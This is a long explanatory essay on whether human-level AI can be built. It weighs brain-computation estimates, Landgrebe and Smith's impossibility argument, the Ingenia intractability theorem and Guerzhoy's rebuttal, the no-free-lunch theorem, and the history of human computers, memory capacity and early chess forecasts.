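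The argument is most likely to fail at its second premise, since a thing can be physically possible without anyone being able to make it. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water at Niagara Falls moved during the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, because the water at Niagara has already moved that way, but people may never be able to make one on purpose. They would need to know where all the water was, and even a tiny error in the starting arrangement would soon produce a different flow. AI Impacts doubts that building intelligence is difficult in this way, but much of the dispute below is about that question.

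### How much computing a brain does

A common unit for computing power is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much would be enough to do what a brain does:

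- The mechanistic method counts events in the brain. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If a signal reaches each of them between once every ten seconds and once a second, there are 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the cost to the whole brain.
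- The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. At body temperature, physics sets a minimum energy of about 3 × 10^(−21) joules for erasing one bit of information, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain can move between its parts.

In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. A single high-end AI chip already exceeds 10^15 at low precision. If he is right, the obstacle is the software, which he warned could be very hard to create. He assumed from the start that a computer can match a brain and asked only how powerful it would need to be, so his figures are not evidence for that assumption.

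In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to reproduce a brain's workings. The answer depends on how much detail matters. They put a model of spiking neurons at about 10^18 FLOP/s, which the fastest supercomputers now exceed. Modelling the electrical behaviour of the neurons' branches raises the figure to about 10^22. Tracking individual molecules would take about 10^43, far beyond any foreseeable computer. Nobody knows for certain which level of detail is sufficient, but brains work reliably despite molecular noise, which is evidence against needing to track individual molecules.

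Small animals give a more practical test. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. The map alone was not enough to simulate the worm on a computer, because it doesn't record how strong each connection is or how chemical messengers change its effect. In 2024 a group in Beijing combined a detailed model of part of this nervous system with a simulated body, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food much as real worms do.

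Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a deliberately crude model, in which all neurons follow the same simple equation and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit the neurons they connect to. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its proboscis to feed, and experiments on living flies mostly confirmed these predictions. In 2025 researchers released the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

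These models reproduced particular circuits and movements, but not everything a worm or fly does, let alone what an individual animal had learned. The fly result is still encouraging for emulation because such a coarse model worked at all. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

### Quantum brains and living bodies

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is non-computable, so he needed a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, since Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore looked to a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that quantum states form in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that gravity makes these states collapse in a non-computable way.

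Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, credit Penrose and Hameroff's proposal with taking seriously the need for a physical mechanism, but call it highly contested. One difficulty is that heat disrupts quantum states. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10^(−13) seconds, while neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times of up to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still shorter than the timescale of neurons. If Penrose and Hameroff were right, the first step of the argument from machine superiority, that each human task is computable, would be in doubt. That wouldn't make human-level AI impossible, because AI doesn't have to run on a Turing machine. As Chalmers notes, engineers could try to build a device that uses the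 same physical process.

Bishop and Nasuto themselves object to the idea that running the right computation is enough to produce a mind. They argue that a physical system computes something only relative to an observer who decides which symbols the system's states stand for. They locate consciousness in metabolism, through which a living body continually rebuilds itself and so has a stake in what happens to it. On this view, a simulated brain would have no experiences, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

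This is a serious position about consciousness, and it allows that artefacts with the right physical organisation could be conscious. It has much less bearing on competence. Although a simulated storm isn't wet, a simulated clerk who multiplies 317 by 913 still gets 289,421, which anyone can use. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues more generally that emulating a process can sometimes amount to carrying it out, especially when the process handles information.

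### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

In the most ambitious recent argument against AGI, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever have a complete description of a brain. They made the argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it against the argument from physics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They are strict materialists, and their argument doesn't rely on exotic physics. They don't deny that a computer could calculate a brain's behaviour if it had such a description.

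They divide systems into two kinds. The first is the "logic system", whose behaviour explicit equations capture. Almost everything engineers build is a logic system. The second is the "complex system", which exchanges energy with its surroundings, gains and loses parts, and changes its behaviour with its context. Tiny differences in a complex system can grow into large ones. Organisms, conversations and the weather are all complex systems. The argument can be put in five steps.

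1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of one complex system, the organism, inside others, such as nature and society.
3. Nobody can derive an adequate model of such a system from physics, because nobody can obtain its equations and starting conditions.
4. Nobody can learn an adequate model from data, because past behaviour is an unreliable sample of future behaviour.
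5. Therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence.

Step 3 is their answer to Deutsch. In quantum mechanics, the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

turns the state of an isolated system at one moment into its state a time t later. H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of all the particles, and ħ is a constant of nature. To use this formula for a brain, someone would have to write down H and measure the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles. They would also have to include the surroundings, because a brain is never isolated. Landgrebe and Smith add that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is only a conjecture. Moreover, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce one possible course of events, and wouldn't predict an open environment.

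They are surely right that nobody will measure 10^26 particles in a living head, which rules out emulating a brain particle by particle. It rules out emulation at the level of neurons only if the finer detail matters to intelligence, and the fly model suggests that much of it may not. Systems that learn from examples don't need such measurements, so the argument depends heavily on step 4.

### A gamble that grows and shrinks

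Step 4 depends on the idea of ergodicity. A process X is ergodic, in the sense that matters here, if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average over a single history of length T, and the right side, E[X], is the average over many parallel histories at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at rest. Over a long time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so watching one molecule for long enough is as informative as photographing them all at once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ.

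They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Someone who starts with £100 has either £150 or £60 after one round, an average of £105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, so average wealth grows by 5% a round, even though three of the four results are losses.

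The typical player wins about as often as they lose. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth falls by about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the average wealth is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and only about one in seven gets them. A few enormous fortunes produce the high average, and someone who used it to predict their own future would probably be ruined.

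Machine learning also relies on averages. Training adjusts a model f to make its average error small on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. A low result indicates good future performance only if new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike any of the examples.

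The gamble doesn't support that conclusion, because the rule that generates wealth in this game is easy to learn from a single history, even though the wealth itself is non-ergodic. A learner who writes down the multiplier after each round will soon notice that it is 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half, and this pattern is the same for every player and in every period. The learner can use it to work out both the 5% growth and the 5% decline, and decide not to play.

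Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack such recurring patterns. But then the lack of patterns, rather than non-ergodicity, would make learning impossible. Their argument therefore depends on the much stronger claim that human life contains too few stable patterns for any learner to become competent. They concede that large language models capture most of syntax, so at least one part of human behaviour has enough. The formula for training error doesn't establish the stronger claim. It shows only that a learner that succeeds on past examples may fail on new ones, which is also true of people starting a new job.

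They also make the testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Almost every long message to a chatbot is a new sequence, and so is the first proof of an open mathematical problem. A weaker version, that performance declines as situations become less familiar, is plausible, but it also applies to people.

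### An exact copy or a competent stranger

Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much. An AGI needs to fall within the range of human ability, and no human predicts the world exactly. For example, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers fall well short of that, and Rapaport thinks the sensible comparison is the total number of serious accidents. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that this is often an advantage because an agent that took everything into account would never act.

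Landgrebe and Smith reply that they do not demand a perfect model. In their view, mathematics cannot produce a good enough model of any complex system, even of a parrot that solves an unfamiliar foraging problem at the first attempt. This reply is consistent with their book, which defines AGI as coping with the world about as well as people do. But under that definition, showing that no model can predict what a particular brain will do next is not enough. They would have to show that every obtainable model copes worse than people, and the unpredictability of complex systems doesn't establish that.

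Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, draws an analogy between brains and hurricanes. Forecasters cannot say far in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves like a hurricane. Similarly, engineers may never build a replica of Simon that makes all his choices, but they may still build something that chooses as intelligently as he does. He compares the demand for an exact replica to telling musicians in the 1980s that a drum machine cannot make music unless it sounds exactly like a human drummer.

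The comparison with Niagara now looks less worrying for AGI. An engineer who only needs a waterfall can build one with a pump, even though recreating the last ten minutes of the falls is hopeless.

Rapaport also questions the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say it is mathematically impossible, like a program that solves the halting problem. But they offer no proof comparable to the one for the halting problem. According to Rapaport, they show only that known mathematical methods don't fully capture complex systems. To rule out future methods, they cite eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics could not happen. He compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

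Landgrebe and Smith answer that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which extends only to regularities, so waiting for better mathematics is pointless. That may be true, but it is an unproven conjecture about people. The comparison with perpetual motion also weakens their case. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, and nobody has ever seen one. Physical systems with human-level intelligence are common, and on Landgrebe and Smith's own account they break no laws.

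### Learning without a theory

It may be impossible to build such a system without first understanding it. Landgrebe and Smith think that engineering always requires a mathematical model good enough to predict how the machine will behave. Elsewhere they concede to other critics that, although engineers need a way to test a machine, the test need not be mathematical. They give the example of car tyres. There is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car, but manufacturers make good tyres by trying out materials and measuring how well they grip.

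Developers train neural networks in a similar way. They choose a flexible formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs improve, so nobody has to write down equations for conversation. The universal approximation theorem shows that even a simple kind of network, if it is large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right numbers. It also assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response in human life keeps changing. But a fixed function can give changing responses if its input includes recent events. For example, a system can follow the fixed rule "Answer in the language in which you were last addressed" and still switch languages when the speaker does.

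Their position is hardest to reconcile with a fact they state themselves, that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. This ability is what they mean by intelligence, and as materialists they must accept that a physical mechanism produces it. Either that mechanism has an adequate model of its surroundings, in which case such models exist, or it works without one, in which case a machine might too.

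Simon thinks that people manage without an exact model of the world. They can't predict the weather a month ahead, so they pack an umbrella and suncream. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People rely on rules of thumb that usually work and sometimes fail badly, and a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human coping doesn't show that brains are not computers, but they say they never claimed it did. They maintain that organisms are complex systems, that machines are logic systems, and that no logic system can do what an organism does. If a machine is defined as something whose behaviour its engineers can model, this comes close to settling the question by definition. A neural network whose abilities surprise its developers fits that definition poorly.

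Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or a model of anything. Blind variation and selection can therefore find a mechanism that copes with an unpredictable world, so people ought to be able to find one faster by using their intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith respond that engineers cannot reproduce evolution because nobody has a mathematical account of how it works. Chalmers allows that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck or a history too long and complicated to repeat. It had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, and we can't tell from the laws of physics how much of that a deliberate search could do without.

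## Complexity results about whether human-level AI can be learned from data

Engineers who can't write down equations for human thought can still train a program on examples of what people do. Whether this is feasible depends on how much data and computation it takes to find a program with the right behaviour.

Suppose a panel has n switches and a lamp, and a hidden rule determines whether the lamp is on for each setting of the switches. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 300 switches have 2^300, far too many to try. If the rule could be anything, a learner can infer nothing about the settings it hasn't seen, so it would have to see nearly all of them. Now suppose the learner knows that the lamp follows one of the 300 switches. Each random setting eliminates about half of the remaining wrong switches, and after 15 examples the chance that any wrong one is left is below 1%.

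The panel is the same size in both cases, but in one the learner knows something about the rule. The dispute about learning human behaviour is largely over which case it resembles.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that nobody can in practice create human-level AI by machine learning. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human behaviour exists, but they deny that anyone can find it with realistic resources.

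Their argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations s with behaviours b that people might show in them. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Strings of 0s and 1s encode the situations and behaviours, and n is the maximum length of a situation's string.

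The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given an integer K and a way of drawing examples from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s. K is the memory available for storing the program. The left side is the probability that A responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random guess would succeed. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them in any given situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

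Ingenia has to do only slightly better than that. Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. For n = 100 and d = 2, that is 0.0001, so a success rate of 1.01% would be enough in the example. δ(n) can be just as small, so Ingenia's training may also fail almost every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this problem is NP-hard, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. If an NP-hard problem had an efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check would have one too. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method, which would make this one intractable. That belief is essentially the conjecture P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

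### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings x of n bits, each with a label y that is 0 or 1. The solver can draw as many examples as time allows, and knows that one of two cases holds:

- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- Chance: no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

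As n grows, the extra term in the chance case becomes smaller than 1/n^d for every d, so it is negligible. The solver has to find out which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different. A solver who has found no good program can't conclude that none exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

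1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set K = k. Guessing is now right half the time.
3. Run M on examples from the source, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

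In the perfect case a good program exists, so every run of M has a non-negligible probability of finding a program that does better than guessing. If that probability were 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail would be less than 1%. In the chance case no program does better than guessing. The four steps therefore give the right answer with high probability and a moderate amount of computation, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

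### Systems as "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that companies have no basis for calling AGI inevitable, because the search for it is bound to succeed in practice only if there is an efficient procedure. They also say that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one substantial capacity such as language. They call such systems "decoys", which seem human in casual use but not under rigorous testing. In their view, higher scores don't change this, because a system will still be wrong in exponentially many situations.

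They also don't think that engineers could build a mind one capacity at a time. If engineers could efficiently learn and combine the parts, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

According to Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the scale by estimating that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. That is roughly the number of 900-bit strings. Gyges compares their reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have evolved. The comparison is fair to the estimate but not to the theorem, whose proof doesn't depend on counting situations. The estimate is alarming only if every situation needs a separate lesson. Autocorrect on a phone, for example, does better than chance without examining every text that someone could type.

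The conclusion about existing systems would be doubtful even if the theorem applied to human behaviour. "Non-negligible" describes what happens as n grows without limit, so the standard doesn't apply to a particular system with inputs of bounded length. Besides, a method that doesn't always succeed may still succeed sometimes. Whether today's systems approximate human behaviour has to be tested, and van Rooij and colleagues cite some tests in which the resemblance broke down.

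### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic flaw. D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it stands for any distribution from which an efficient program can draw examples.

The change matters at step 2, where M receives examples from an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. These examples need not resemble human behaviour, so a method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on them. The four steps then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if M can learn from every such distribution, which the appendix to the original paper assumes.

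Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient process can generate. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, are quick to calculate but scramble their input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is this hard to learn, and much of it plainly isn't. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, which exclude most conceivable responses to a position.

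Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions about other tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are these photographs and the behaviours are their labels, the mathematics stays the same, and the proof would imply that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs. Yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. One could answer that ImageNet is intractable and the researchers were lucky, so Guerzhoy adds a trivial task, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this is intractable to learn as well.

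Van Rooij and colleagues called their result a lower bound, on the grounds that real engineers have worse data than Ingenia and must meet a higher standard. Guerzhoy answers that they made the problem easier in those respects but may have made it harder in another, by requiring a method that works for every distribution. Their result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

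A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. People can carry out algorithms whose results are impossible to learn from examples, but this fact is a weak substitute for such a description. Someone could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, and no learner without the key could predict the encrypted text. Other people couldn't predict it either, so failing to do so hardly shows a lack of general intelligence. And when people work through an algorithm on paper, the examples can include their working. A learner that sees 951, 3,170 and 285,300 written under 317 × 913 has much more information about the method than one that sees only 289,421.

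Van Rooij has stressed that D is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate it. Guerzhoy considers this condition far too weak, because it allows hash functions and strings that no person would produce. In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest presented the theorem as established and did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They predicted that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They also argued that no efficient procedure can generate theories of the mind, and Radboud University reported their warning that it is a fallacy to think cognitive science can be automated. Guerzhoy's reply has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

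As things stand, Guerzhoy's objection refutes the claim that AGI has been proved intractable. He acknowledges that it doesn't show AGI is tractable. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, but nobody has proved that it has the kind that makes learning tractable.

### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy if the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables. Take the formula

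(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

If y is false, then "x or y" requires x to be true, while "not x or y" requires it to be false. So y must be true, and "not y or z" then makes z true. Each value forces the next, so a computer can follow such chains through thousands of variables without trying every combination. You can't tell whether a particular formula is this easy just from knowing that satisfiability is NP-hard.

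*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the argument that machines will struggle to find mathematical proofs because the general problem is provably complex. That result concerns the worst case across infinitely many statements, so it is much less relevant if the ones mathematicians care about are easier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. This is consistent with the complexity theorems, which never implied that this particular proof was out of reach.

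The philosopher Jerry Fodor's older argument about the mind has a similar weakness. He held that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out what an event leaves unchanged. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that this problem is intractable in general, but that nobody claims people always solve it exactly. A machine would therefore only need guesses as good as people's to match them on this problem.

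*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Good encryption depends on problems that seem to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case, and greater intelligence may not help much in solving them. But people can't solve these problems either, so their difficulty is weak evidence about whether human-level AI is feasible.

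### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem can seem to rule out general learning altogether. For yes-or-no questions, a simple version runs as follows. Let there be N possible inputs, and hence 2^N ways of labelling them "yes" or "no". Choose some of the inputs for training and leave at least one out. Then every learner L satisfies

(1/2^N) Σ err(L, f) = 1/2

The sum runs over all labellings f, and err(L, f) is the expected fraction of the left-out inputs that L mislabels after training on f's labels for the other inputs.

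As with the next digit after 0, 0, 0, half of the labellings that fit the training examples assign "yes" to any input left out of them and half assign "no", so either answer is right half the time.

So no learner is best for all problems. But the average gives every labelling the same weight, and almost all labellings are patternless. For 1,000 inputs, fewer than one labelling in a million has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list of its labels. The theorem doesn't exclude a learner that does very well on the problems that arise in the real world, as long as it does correspondingly badly on problems that never arise.

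François Chollet cited the theorem in 2017 as evidence that general intelligence does not exist, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has used it similarly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI points out that human brains still work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. People would cope badly in a universe whose future had no relation to its past that could be described compactly, but an AI does not need to work in such a universe. MIRI also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who considers the theorem trivial because it amounts to the claim that no method beats brute-force search on random problems.

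A learner's built-in assumptions are called its inductive bias, and a suitable one can greatly reduce the data it needs. Suppose a neural network layer takes a 100-by-100-pixel picture and produces 10,000 outputs. If every pixel connects to every output, training has to set 100 million numbers. A convolutional network instead applies the same small detector at every position, and a three-by-three-pixel detector has only nine numbers to set. Whatever it learns about edges in one corner then applies everywhere else. This works because objects look much the same wherever they appear in a photograph, and it wouldn't help if the pixels were scrambled. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find an inductive bias good enough for AGI, but no one has proved that they can't.

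### Evolution and childhood

Human beings show that a good enough inductive bias exists. A brain that uses 20 watts consumes about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in eighteen years, roughly the electricity a European household uses in one year. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million in those eighteen years, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. Children also learn by looking, touching and trying things out, but the total data they receive is still limited.

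Children start learning with brains already shaped by evolution, a search that took billions of years. But the genome they inherit is fairly compact. It has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four possible letters, so it would fit into about 750 megabytes. The genome is not a complete recipe for a brain, since a growing body also needs a living cell to read it. Still, its size suggests that the innate part of human learning is not astronomically large.

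Evolution managed the search because it did not draw organisms at random. Natural selection keeps the random mutations that help, and working designs tend to resemble other working designs. Gyges gives the example of the proteins that detect red and green in human eyes, which are about 96% similar. Changing one into the other takes only a few steps, whereas random assembly would have almost no chance of producing either from scratch.

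Guerzhoy (2026) argues that evolution poses a problem for anyone who thinks that the mind is physical and that no efficient process can produce human-level language. A physical process on Earth did produce it, so such a person must believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second option is not absurd, because only planets where the unlikely event happened would have anyone around to ask. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. But a less drastic explanation follows from his reply to van Rooij and colleagues. Intractability concerns how the computing resources needed grow across all cases of a problem, and evolution had to solve only one case, which may have been much easier than the worst.

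The existence of people therefore shows that a physical process with limited resources can produce human-level cognition, and childhood shows that a learner with a suitable inductive bias can acquire human abilities from a practical amount of experience. Neither fact refutes the Ingenia Theorem, which is about learning from every efficiently generated distribution. Evolution did not work from a sample of human behaviour, and a child starts with an evolved brain.

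Current training methods may also need more data or computing power than anyone can supply, or evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky in producing human intelligence, as Chalmers allows. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

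## The historical record: arithmetic, memory and games

Theory doesn't settle whether engineers can build human-level AI, so people on both sides also argue from history. Machines have taken over one kind of mental work after another, starting with arithmetic, and each time people drew conclusions about the work machines still couldn't do.

### The end of the human computer

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Observatories and armies employed computers in large groups and split long calculations into steps so simple that nobody needed to understand the whole. During the Second World War, computers at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them women, worked out the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. Each path took a person with a desk calculator about twenty hours. ENIAC, an electronic machine that engineers at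 the same university built for this job, needed about thirty seconds. It could do 5,000 additions a second when the army showed it to the press in February 1946.

Yet in November of that year an abacus beat an electric calculator in a public contest in Tokyo. Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, an abacus champion from the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry, faced Thomas Wood, an American private who had won a contest for the best calculator operator in Japan. Kojima gives the results in *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*. Matsuzaki added fifty numbers of three to six digits in 1 minute 15 seconds, while Wood took 2 minutes. Matsuzaki also won at subtraction, division and a set of mixed problems. Wood won only at multiplication, and the final score was 4–1.

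Fifty such numbers contain about 225 digits, so Matsuzaki entered three digits a second and Wood fewer than two. The calculator could add faster than that, so Wood's typing was probably the slow part. In multiplication the machine does more work for each digit typed, which may be why Wood won there. ENIAC could have done the fifty additions in a hundredth of a second, but someone would first have had to enter the numbers.

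The American army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* reported that "the machine age tool took a step backward". Toshio Kashio, a young Japanese engineer, read about the contest and was more interested in the losing machine, according to Literary Hub's *How Complex Math and Human Innovation Created the Calculator*. Casio, the company that grew out of his work with his brother, says the two completed a desk-sized electric calculator in 1957. Abacus users were still winning such contests. Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator* mentions victories in London in 1958 and in Seattle and New York in 1959.

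Electronic computers ended the profession of human computer within about twenty years. John Glenn still asked the mathematician Katherine Johnson to check his flight computer's figures by hand before he orbited the Earth in 1962. Some human computers became programmers, including the six women who first programmed ENIAC.

Newspapers called the new machines "giant brains". In *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley argued that a machine that can calculate, draw conclusions and make choices can think. The inference was natural, because arithmetic takes people years of schooling and a lot of concentration. But ENIAC couldn't read a sentence, and its operators often spent days replugging cables to set up a new problem.

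### A lifetime in a few hundred megabytes

The psychologist Thomas Landauer found a way to measure how much information people can retrieve from memory, though they can only guess how much the brain stores. Merkle (1988) explains the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. Someone who can reliably pick the picture they saw out of two has retained at least one bit about it, and someone who can pick it out of four has retained at least two. To allow for guessing, Landauer often used scores from people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent studying.

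People stored close to two bits a second in memory for every kind of material. At that rate, seventy years of sixteen waking hours a day would produce about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer's published 1986 estimate was a little over a billion bits, and he trusted it only to within a factor of ten.

A typical personal computer of 1986 had a hard disk of about 20 megabytes, so at most a roomful of them could have matched a person's memory. A CD-ROM, then a new product, held about 650 megabytes. A phone with 256 gigabytes of storage can now hold about 700 such lifetimes of memory.

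Estimates based on anatomy are far higher. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or about 270,000 times as much as 370 megabytes. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) adds that the rewiring of synapses, or even DNA and RNA, might store much more, so limited space is a weak argument against the idea that people keep everything. Landauer measured what people could show they remembered, so his figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle and anything they failed to remember when tested.

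Even the higher figure is now within reach, since manufacturers sell single drives that hold over 100 million megabytes. Merkle concluded from Landauer's estimate that people could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than they already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. Organising it turned out to be the hard part. Storing a lot of information, as an encyclopedia on CD-ROM does, is not enough to make a mind. A person's memory also selects and summarises, and *Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes how this saves space and avoids searching through details that will never matter. In 2025, GPT-5 still scored zero for retaining what it had just learned, although it ran on computers with vast storage.

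### Chess, Go and failed forecasts

Early AI researchers expected success at games and proofs to lead quickly to success at everything else. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs. The roboticist Hans Moravec judged in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* that it did so about as well as a novice human logician. Two years later, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do within twenty years.

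The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared this programme to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that a good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, while a program has to count through the moves one by one. He thought early success at simple problems was no more a step towards human intelligence than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. A chess program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, but the world champion program that Simon and Newell had predicted took another thirty years.

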